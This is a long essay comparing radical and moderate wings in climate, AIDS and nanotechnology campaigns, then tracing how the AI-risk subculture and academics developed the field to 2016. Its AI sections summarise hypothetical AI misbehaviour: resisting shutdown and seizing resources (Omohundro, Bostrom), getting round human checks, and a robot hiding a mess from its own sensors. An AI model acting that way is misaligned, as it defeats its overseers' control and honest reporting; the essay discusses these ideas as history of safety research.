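In 2012 McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. His organisation, 350.org, then began pressing universities and other institutions to sell, or "divest", their shares in fossil fuel companies. This agenda was radical because most climate activists wanted limits on carbon emissions without singling out one industry. But students pursued it mostly through petitions, rallies and meetings. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that 749 institutions with about $5.5 trillion in investments were taking part by September 2017. The share prices of the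 big fossil fuel companies hardly reacted.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (who also mapped environmental groups' ties to business) looked for an effect on the climate debate instead. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change from 300 newspapers, published between 2011 and 2015. They used text-analysis software to map which people and issues appeared together, then scored each by how central it was. Roberts mentions that the method involved eigenvectors, which suggests they used a standard measure called eigenvector centrality. An issue's score is then proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, weighted by how often the newspapers mention them together.

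Schifeling and Hoffman first checked whether McKibben, 350.org and divestment became more prominent. They then checked whether the demand for divestment spread beyond the people who had made it, and whether other issues moved as well. From late 2012 into 2013, divestment and traditional liberal issues rose together and came to dominate the map. The liberal issues' scores grew by 97% on average, and the carbon tax's by 134%. Both groups slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but remained more central than at the start.

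In an article for The Conversation, Schifeling and Hoffman add that the campaign helped spread financial terms such as "stranded assets", meaning coal, oil and gas reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. The term appeared in *The Economist*, *Fortune* and *Bloomberg*, and people such as the governor of the Bank of England began giving a version of the activists' warning. This looks like widening. Schifeling and Hoffman also quote Russell Train, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who thanked God for the combative campaigner David Brower because he made it easy for everyone else to be reasonable. But their findings aren't evidence of contrast, because they measured the prominence of issues and didn't ask whether anyone thought better of moderate groups.

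Their causal claim is also weaker than the numbers make it look. Severe weather was one of the issues that moved towards the centre, but Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, and President Obama announced a climate plan the following June. Newspapers would have covered both without McKibben, and we can't observe what the coverage would have been without the divestment campaign. If the measure was eigenvector centrality, it could also exaggerate his influence, because an issue's score rises when journalists mention it alongside another issue that is rising. An article that explained divestment and briefly mentioned a carbon tax would have made both look more central.

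Carbon Tracker, a London group of financial analysts and environmentalists, made the financial version of the argument before McKibben did. He took the figures in his *Rolling Stone* article from its 2011 report, *Unburnable Carbon*. McKibben may therefore have made a respectable idea famous, whereas Schifeling and Hoffman describe respectable people translating a radical idea. The analysts, McKibben and the central banker are still a plausible example of a division of labour.

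For comparison, Schifeling and Hoffman looked at Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a 2014 book that blamed capitalism itself for climate change. It had much less effect on the debate, and they suggest that a radical idea needs to be close enough to mainstream views for someone to translate it. Their explanation is plausible, but the book came out just before the 2014–15 slump, and their data covered little more than a year after its publication. Roberts also points out that the American debate was unusual because one of the two main parties denied that the problem existed. Even wanting a climate policy counted as liberal, so there was a lot of room to widen the debate.

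### Insulate Britain

Insulate Britain combined a fairly mild agenda with radical tactics. In autumn 2021 its members repeatedly blocked the M25 and other roads to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. The London Economic reported that within three weeks half of Britons strongly opposed the protests and as many as 73% thought the group was harming its own cause. In February 2022 the group announced "with an extremely heavy heart" that it had failed (The Earthbound Report, *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?*, 2022).

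Social Change Lab, which also ran the Just Stop Oil surveys, thinks the protests did more good than that. Its researcher Cathy Rogers used Insulate Britain as an example when she told Transformer how radical flanks can help or harm a movement. The Lab credits the protests with massively raising the profile of home insulation, and says moderate groups working on insulation then gained traction and won real policy changes. Transformer's article gives no figures to support these claims.

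The Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* gives a timeline. Labour added insulation to its core platform in April 2022, reports of a government plan followed in June, and the government announced a £1 billion scheme in November. But the Fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that such protest works.

Energy prices are a strong rival explanation. In early 2022 millions of British households were about to pay an extra £693 a year for energy, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed prices higher. Businesses and charities, including the Confederation of British Industry, were asking ministers for an insulation programme that could save households £500 a year. Both main parties had also promised large programmes in their 2019 manifestos, two years before protesters blocked the M25. The Conservatives had promised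 £9.2 billion for energy efficiency in homes, schools and hospitals, so a £1 billion scheme doesn't look much like a concession to protesters.

The claim about publicity is easier to believe. The University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain*, a blog post from the time of the protests, notes that a small group of activists had got its demands into national newspapers. Extinction Rebellion had found this harder with each repeat of its occupations of central London. Showing that moderates benefited, though, would require comparing their donations, press coverage or meetings with ministers before and after the blockades, and separating the effect of the blockades from that of the energy bills.

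### How AIDS activists became credible to researchers

In the late 1980s, AZT was the only approved drug against the AIDS virus, and its benefits didn't last. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) protested to get more drugs tested and approved quickly. In 1988, more than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. In May 1990, about as many demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, and police arrested 82 of them.

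The protests ensured that officials would listen to activists, but protesting was little help in working out which patients a trial should admit. The sociologist Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes four ways activists without scientific qualifications became credible to researchers.

The AIDS activists began by learning the vocabulary of medicine. Harrington stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and understood none of it. After about ten readings she concluded that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing. Activists often started with the plan for a particular trial and from there learned how the drug worked, how the virus behaved biologically and what rules governed drug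 approval.

The AIDS activists took time to learn the science. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but he came to regard Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor. Lein, who had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers expected little of her at first, but many felt obliged to answer her arguments on their merits once she showed that she knew the subject.

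Activists also established themselves as speaking for patients. Researchers needed people with AIDS to join trials and follow the trial rules, and activists could encourage or discourage both. Their claim to represent patients was doubtful. Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one prominent gay researcher asked why they should speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. But they had convinced researchers that they could say what patients wanted and bring hundreds or thousands of angry people to a protest.

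A third technique was to make moral and scientific arguments support each other. Epstein reports in *Impure Science* (1996) that black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the main federal trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28% and 11%. Activists said this was unfair, since a trial was often the only way to get a new drug. They also said it was bad science, because results from white gay men might not hold for everyone who would later take the drug. Researchers who wanted a uniform group of participants then had to defend that choice on both moral and scientific grounds.

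Finally, activists took sides in existing disputes among experts. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor of medicine, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients and strict rules to get a clean result, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, explained the distinction to his readers, and activists backed the pragmatic side.

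They had good practical reasons to. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to remain eligible for future trials. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took extra drugs during them, so the strict rules were producing some unclean data.

AIDS activists had won much of the argument by October 1990, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that supported many of their proposals. In one, the biostatistician David Byar and his colleagues called for more flexible rules on who could enter trials and for patients to help plan them. Byar said later that specialists had already known most of this but hadn't been using it. So the activists seem to have changed what researchers did more than what they knew. Having some experts who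 already agreed with them helped a great deal.

AIDS activists also won formal power. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, overruled reluctant researchers and opened the meetings of the federal trials network. Twenty-two community representatives received seats on its committees, including the one that decided which studies to fund. In return, Fauci wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric.

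Bargaining probably explains part of this, but unusually, the same people often both posed the threat and negotiated. Before the 1990 protest, Peter Staley of ACT UP suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it. Epstein thinks political pressure was necessary at some points but couldn't have given activists their influence by itself. His evidence comes largely from documents and interviews with the people involved, so it is much better for explaining how researchers came to listen to activists than for showing what would have happened without the protests.

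### The price of getting closer

The activists who sat on committees soon knew far more than other members of ACT UP. Epstein cites another scholar who described a gap between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. One member described a meeting where a few people threw acronyms at each other and complained of overwork, while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back.

The gap was also one of sex, race and class. Men in ACT UP's New York chapter met officials routinely, but its Women's Caucus had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting. The caucus pressed officials into holding a national conference on women and HIV in December 1990. As the conference ended, three caucus members met men from ACT UP's treatment committee in the hotel lobby, who were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

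Some of the women then proposed that nobody from ACT UP meet government officials in person for six months. Harrington couldn't believe that people wanted to refuse the seats they had all been demanding. The core of his committee left to form the Treatment Action Group, which was smaller and chose its members. In San Francisco, activists who wanted to focus on getting drugs to patients broke away from those who also wanted to fight inequality in health care.

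Working with researchers changed what some activists believed. Several leading activists, particularly on the East Coast, moved back towards supporting strict trials because they wanted reliable answers. Others accused them of losing touch with patients. Epstein finds little evidence that officials had bought the insiders off, but the insiders had become less interested in alternative treatments and could now keep advocates of those treatments out of the discussion.

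The AIDS activists who wanted better data had some reason to. In 1990 a study of 56 patients, with no control group, suggested that a drug called ddC worked very well in combination with AZT. By late 1991 perhaps 10,000 people were taking bootleg ddC, and the Food and Drug Administration approved the combination in June 1992. The next year, a much larger trial found no overall benefit over AZT alone. Activists had learned enough to be credible to researchers, but both groups could still be wrong.

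Epstein says AIDS is an unusual case in science. Medicine is more open to outsiders than most fields, and gay communities already had organisations, money and many educated members. Most importantly, the researchers couldn't run their trials without the people the activists represented. A self-taught critic of physics or computer science can learn the language and take sides in expert disputes, but rarely has anything the experts need.

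### Drexler and the chemists

Nanotechnology is the closest of these cases to AI risk, because its radicals were futurists who made extreme claims but used quiet methods. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules precisely into place. He wrote that they could end pollution, greatly extend human life and help people settle the solar system. They might also copy themselves, and he warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" were basic threats to life on Earth. A popular book had named AI as a danger to everyone 14 years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

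Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. It attracted transhumanists, supporters of space colonies, and cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Drexler also sought scientific standing. He published a paper on molecular engineering in 1981, received a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1991, and published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

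Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later called it the "trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology. In 1996 he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, and he became a leading advocate of a national research programme. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The initiative defined the field mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covered much ordinary chemistry and materials science. By 2003 so many people were using "nanotechnology" for other things that Drexler had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

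The dangers described in Drexler's book became an embarrassment just as funding was arriving. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* about machines that copy themselves. Smalley replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. The Foresight Institute says he did so because he feared for government funding. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) explains that Smalley did believe talk of dangers threatened public support, but that he also had scientific objections, which he and Drexler debated in four published letters.

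Smalley originally argued that an assembler would need fingers to control many atoms at once, and that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours.

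Smalley then pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that nobody can make steel, silicon or most other important industrial materials that way. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors and mechanical arms to control which molecules met, and this would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work. He argued that to do better, the arm would need something very much like an enzyme at its end, which would again require water.

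It's hard for an outsider to say who won. Drexler was right that Smalley had begun by attacking a design Drexler hadn't proposed, and Smalley was right that Drexler hadn't shown that a wide range of reactions would work. Drexler also treated errors and control as problems of systems engineering, while Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world" when the talk turned to real chemistry. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". He mentioned essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

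### Who got the word and the money

President Bush signed a nanotechnology act two days after the letters appeared. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* reports that the act authorised $3.7 billion for research, and that Drexler wanted some of this to go to molecular manufacturing. An earlier version of the bill had provided for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", a much less contentious subject. In an open letter to the president, Drexler complained that the new interest in nanotechnology had moved resources into short-term work.

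Drexler may have helped his rivals get government funding. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to him, argued that politicians thought they were investing in his vision and would have been less keen to fund products such as stain-resistant trousers. Meanwhile, Mark Modzelewski, who led the industry's trade association, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". Drexler's 1992 testimony to a Senate subcommittee gives the magazine's claim some support, because the subcommittee's chairman, Al Gore, was vice president when the programme began. But it's only a claim about what legislators were thinking, and they also heard from Nobel laureates and companies.

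If the claim is right, the credentialed scientists benefited from a positive radical flank effect and the radicals gained very little. This resembles the first row of Gupta's table, where the moderates dissociate and the target makes concessions to them alone. Smalley apparently feared assimilation, in which frightened voters would treat carbon research and self-replicating robots as the same thing. Calling assemblers impossible guarded strongly against this, but it also removed any reason for the programme to study their dangers.

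A committee of the National Research Council later did the study of self-assembly and also considered Drexler's proposals. In 2006 it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended experiments. This was more favourable to Drexler than Smalley had been, but it didn't make assemblers central to the programme. Nobody has built an assembler since, so the chemists may have been right to spend the money on something else.

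Drexler had better scientific credentials than the AIDS activists but was less successful at persuading experts. He was asking chemists to accept a new branch of chemistry, while the activists asked researchers to choose a kind of trial that some already favoured. The chemists could also continue their work without him.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of radicalism | Who held the credentials | Did moderates dissociate? | Outcome |
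|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Radical agenda, mostly lawful methods | Climate scientists, financial analysts and central bankers | No general break, but financiers used their own terms | Milder policies gained coverage; McKibben's share of the credit is uncertain |
| Insulate Britain | Fairly mild agenda, radical tactics | Building experts, charities and business groups | Politicians condemned the blockades; established groups campaigned separately | Publicity and later policy, with energy prices a likely cause |
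| AIDS treatment | Radical tactics, with increasingly technical demands | Medical researchers; activists taught themselves | The most expert activists formed their own group | Changes to trials and seats on committees, but a divided movement |
| Nanotechnology | Radical claims, quiet methods | Chemists, though Drexler had a doctorate | Yes, publicly and completely | The scientists kept the word and the money; Drexler's goal lost out |

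All four cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often such efforts succeed. Even the one that failed involved a man whose book launched a field. Most small groups with an alarming theory never draw a response from a Nobel laureate, and few historians write about campaigns that nobody noticed.

Muehlhauser (2017) faced a version of this problem when he studied how donors had helped small fields to grow. He looked for examples in histories of philanthropy and a large American almanac of the subject, which presumably contain more successes than failures. He did include a section on "failure modes", which covered molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. Cryonicists had an even harder time than Drexler. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology, whose members study living things at low temperatures, changed its bylaws to keep them out.

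Famous successes can also make radicals look more useful than they were. Even if nine out of ten successful movements had a radical flank, that would be evidence that radicals help only if a smaller share of failed movements had one. Most movements of any size, successful or not, have somebody outsiders consider extreme. Chenoweth and Schock counted failed campaigns as well as successful ones and found that the benefit of an armed flank was about zero on average.

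A fairer way to sample might be to take every technological danger that some small group was warning about in 1986 and trace each one to the present. *Engines of Creation* would supply two, assemblers and thinking machines.

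## What did the subculture and the academics each do for AI risk up to 2016?

Others had seen a danger in thinking machines before Drexler. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine smarter than people could design a still smarter one, which could do the same, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

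Very few people worked on that proviso for the next 35 years. When serious work began, the subculture wrote up many of the arguments at length and kept people talking about them, while academics did most of the respectable publishing and nearly all of the successful publicity. But the two groups overlapped at every stage, and several of the main arguments came from people with university careers.

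### Developing the arguments

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He was 20 and wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be a good one. He soon dropped that assumption. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Institute published itself in 2001, treated creating a mind and making it benevolent as separate problems, and described the design features he thought a benevolent or "Friendly" AI would need. It also discussed how a machine's psychology might differ from a person's. For example, an AI would have no evolved urge to take revenge on its makers, but it wouldn't be kind to them either unless they worked out how to make it so.

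Bostrom was writing about similar questions in academic philosophy. In 2002 he published a paper on "existential risks", meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and listed badly programmed superintelligence among them. The following year he gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

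Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, made the argument more general in 2008. He pointed out that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since it can do little towards the goal without resources and nothing once it is off. Even a chess program could therefore be dangerous if it were capable enough.

The subculture also had an early academic critic, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project might gain a decisive lead, perhaps very fast. Hanson expected progress to come from many sources and spread between competitors, as it had with earlier technologies. They debated again in person in 2011, and neither persuaded the other. MIRI later collected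 the exchange and some follow-up essays in a book of more than 700 pages, too long for a busy AI researcher to read.

### Keeping attention and finding recruits

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that began in November 2006 with sponsorship from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *LessWrong* followed in 2009, and Yudkowsky moved his posts there. Most of them were about reasoning, because he thought people needed to reason better before they could follow the arguments about AI. In 2010 he began a very long Harry Potter fan fiction with the same purpose, and it attracted many readers with no previous interest in AI.

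The National Woman's Party kept its cause alive through two bad decades in a somewhat similar way, but the subculture had no earlier mass movement to preserve. The public also paid some attention to the subject. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, an optimistic book about merging with superhuman machines, sold well after it came out in 2005. The subculture kept alive the narrower claim that somebody had to solve the technical problem of safety before such machines arrived.

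The Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, brought this claim to people who would not have joined a mailing list. The Summits ran from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the AI textbook, spoke in 2007, and the philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009.

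The Institute recruited on a small scale. It invited promising people to stay as visiting fellows, and three of them helped to write *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues), a short public statement of the Institute's case. In November 2012 the Institute held an eight-day research workshop on mathematical logic and probability. MIRI (2013) lists only four participants: Yudkowsky, two Google employees, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. Christiano later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did more than any other paper to bring the subject into mainstream machine learning.

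The Institute changed its approach soon after the workshop. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran it from 2011 to 2015 and later wrote the study of how donors had helped small fields grow, redesigned its website in early 2013. MIRI said the new design reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Some academics put their names to that research. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) listed both the University of Wisconsin and MIRI as affiliations, and used equations to describe how AI systems could behave harmfully and how designers might prevent it.

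The subculture also attracted people who wanted to build AI. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Émile Torres says that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a fairly extensive history in this movement before they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, thinks its ideas were the reason they founded DeepMind. If so, the people warning about dangerous AI were also helping to bring it about.

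### What AI researchers thought in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz set up a panel on AI's long-term future. He was a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs, and none of them came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

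Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they wrote that panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The chairs also saw less urgency than the biologists had faced in 1975, because many AI researchers were disappointed by their field's progress.

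The chairs attributed the fear of catastrophe to novels and films, and the hope of utopia to Kurzweil and others. They mentioned neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky, though Oxford University Press had published work by both men on global catastrophes the year before. The panellists may have read them, since they did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely one was. The panellists also agreed that it would be useful to find ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Funders and researchers took up similar questions six years later.

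### Publishing in respected places

The subculture's first major academic publication came through Bostrom. He edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press, and it contained two chapters by Yudkowsky. One covered psychological biases that lead people to misjudge large risks. The other, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", was about AI itself. Yudkowsky had no degree, but his work now appeared alongside that of established scientists. Bostrom's role as a broker mattered here because he had known Yudkowsky long enough to judge his ideas and had access to a university press.

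Yudkowsky's AI chapter soon reached computer science students. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* appeared in December 2009, four months after the panel's sceptical report. According to a biographical note in Russell's later book *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities use the textbook. In a section on the risks of AI, Russell and Norvig quoted Good, summarised Yudkowsky's chapter and mentioned Omohundro's chess program. According to the *LessWrong* post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, they also cited a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Russell and Norvig concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can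 learn and alter itself.

The *LessWrong* poster was delighted by the mainstream coverage, but the textbook section was in chapter 26 of 27, so many students probably never got to it.

Chalmers's article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", came out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He broke the argument into three premises:

- There will be AI at the human level before long.
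- If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI above the human level.
- If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI far above it.

Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which covered disasters, deliberate restraint and anything else that might prevent machines from reaching their potential. He used "before long" to mean within centuries, which makes the conclusion easier to accept but much less urgent than the subculture believed it was. He then discussed how people might restrict an AI's values or keep it in a virtual world.

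Chalmers acknowledged that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about these issues, and he thanked two people from the Singularity Institute for comments. He noted that most discussion of the subject had taken place outside universities, including on internet forums and at workshops run by the Institute.

The Institute's supporters then cited his article to support their own writing. *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, a draft posted on *LessWrong*, began its sentence about the practical importance of the singularity with "As Chalmers (2010) notes". Readers went through the draft line by line, and one objected that "is of great practical interest" should be "would be", calling the original wording "dark arts", the forum's slang for unfair persuasion. Commenters there could be stricter about some kinds of overclaiming than many journal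 referees.

In 2012 the academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that included a piece by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. It also reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, so the same book contained both the AI profession's scepticism and the theory the profession had largely ignored.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, was the first widely read book on AI risk by a university professor. Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to seek resources and preserve itself. He examined ways to limit what such a machine could do or to give it acceptable goals. He credited several of these proposals to Yudkowsky, including "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they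 knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom organised and refined Yudkowsky's ideas and added many of his own.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, released in June 2016, was a much more conventional AI research paper. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain wrote it with Christiano and researchers from Google, Stanford and OpenAI. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer detects one. It can only occasionally ask a person to check its work. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tended to make discussion needlessly speculative. A researcher could work on any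 of the five problems without believing the subculture's main claim.

### Speaking to the public

The most successful public statements came from people outside the subculture. In spring 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a newspaper article with Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four, but most newspapers presented the article as Hawking's warning, although he had no special expertise in AI.

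The four men did not hide the connection with the subculture. They wrote that little serious research on these questions was happening outside a few small non-profit institutes, and listed MIRI beside the centres at Oxford and Cambridge and Tegmark's new Future of Life Institute. A newspaper reader who had never heard of MIRI would have assumed it was another respectable research centre.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, in private and without journalists. The open letter that followed was very mild. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", mentioned the possibility of ending disease and poverty, and did not mention extinction. Belfield notes that a research agenda accompanied it. Russell and Tegmark wrote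 the agenda with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had been a research associate at MIRI, and they cited MIRI's technical work.

Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel six years earlier, both signed the letter. So did Thomas Dietterich, another panel member, who was by then president of AAAI. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the earlier warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years, mainly because the technology had advanced, and especially because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He also listed deep learning and commercial investment as reasons, but didn't mention the subculture's arguments or Bostrom's book.

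### Raising money

For most of this period the Singularity Institute depended on private donors who already accepted much of its argument. The technology investor Peter Thiel was the largest in its early years, and Jaan Tallinn later became another major donor. The Institute also received thousands of smaller donations, many from *LessWrong* readers. The Future of Humanity Institute had the advantage of belonging to Oxford, where it opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing author who had made a large gift to the university.

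Much more money arrived after the Puerto Rico conference. Elon Musk, who had publicly praised *Superintelligence*, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. In July 2015 the Institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, most of them at universities. MIRI received $250,000.

The difference between the groups was even clearer in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to effective altruism, gave about $5.6 million over five years to Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $500,000 to MIRI at around the same time. MIRI's total from Open Philanthropy later grew to more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. Subculture donors had kept the subject going when it ran on tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but by the time millions were available, most of the money went to people with university posts.

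### From a website to a textbook

The idea that an AI's makers must design it to be benevolent from the start passed between the subculture and the academics several times. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness", using Yudkowsky's word. The table traces the idea through later texts.

| Year | Text | Where it appeared | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
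| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | The Singularity Institute's website | Yudkowsky, as its author |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter on AI | An Oxford University Press book | Yudkowsky, as its author |
| 2009 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, third edition | A leading textbook | Yudkowsky, by name |
| About 2015 | Selman's slides | A talk on involving AI researchers | Russell |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | A technical paper | Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for raising long-term concerns |
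| 2026 | *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* | A paper on research standards | Bostrom, then Russell, Amodei and their co-authors |

Russell and Norvig gave Yudkowsky full credit but changed his idea somewhat. In the passage that MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces, they agreed with him that designers should build friendliness in from the start while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change over time. They then described the challenge as "mechanism design", a term from economics for setting up rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result, and they wanted a system of checks and balances. At least one reader who knew Yudkowsky's views wondered whether they had misread him. He usually focused on giving the machine the right goals in the first place, since a superintelligent machine could probably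 find a way round the checks.

In his slides, Selman credited Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" to Russell. Under the heading of involving AI researchers, he wrote "Friendly AI by design (Russell)". He had some reason to credit Russell, who was developing his own proposals for machines that learn what people want. But an AI researcher in the audience would have thought the term came from the co-author of the textbook.

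A year or so later, Amodei and colleagues did credit the subculture, but they distinguished their own work from it. They cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's book when they described a "futurist community" that worried about the long term. They wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, but more philosophically and without focusing much on modern machine learning.

In the 2026 paper, Keivan Navaie makes a broader claim, that Bostrom's works of 2011 and 2014 were the first to present alignment as a preventive agenda separate from building more capable AI. *Creating Friendly AI* did much the same in 2001. Navaie may simply have cited the best-known academic sources, as most scholars do in a background paragraph. Other recent papers still name Yudkowsky alongside Bostrom.

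### New names for the institute and the problem

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. According to MIRI (2013), it had agreed the change with Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on technology and had bought the Summit the previous month, to avoid confusion between the two.

The choice of a bland replacement was more deliberate. In MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the new name's failure to explain what the organisation did was "a feature, not a bug". In market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a *LessWrong* member was glad that newcomers would no longer start with "all kinds of weird initial associations".

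The name of the problem changed more gradually, and in this case the subculture took its vocabulary from an academic. Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" had a capital F to show that it was a technical term, but most people would still have pictured a friendly robot. In November 2014 Russell called for AI that was provably aligned with human values, and he is usually credited with the phrase "value alignment". About a month later MIRI released a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Yudkowsky also adopted "alignment" and credited Russell with coining "value alignment problem".

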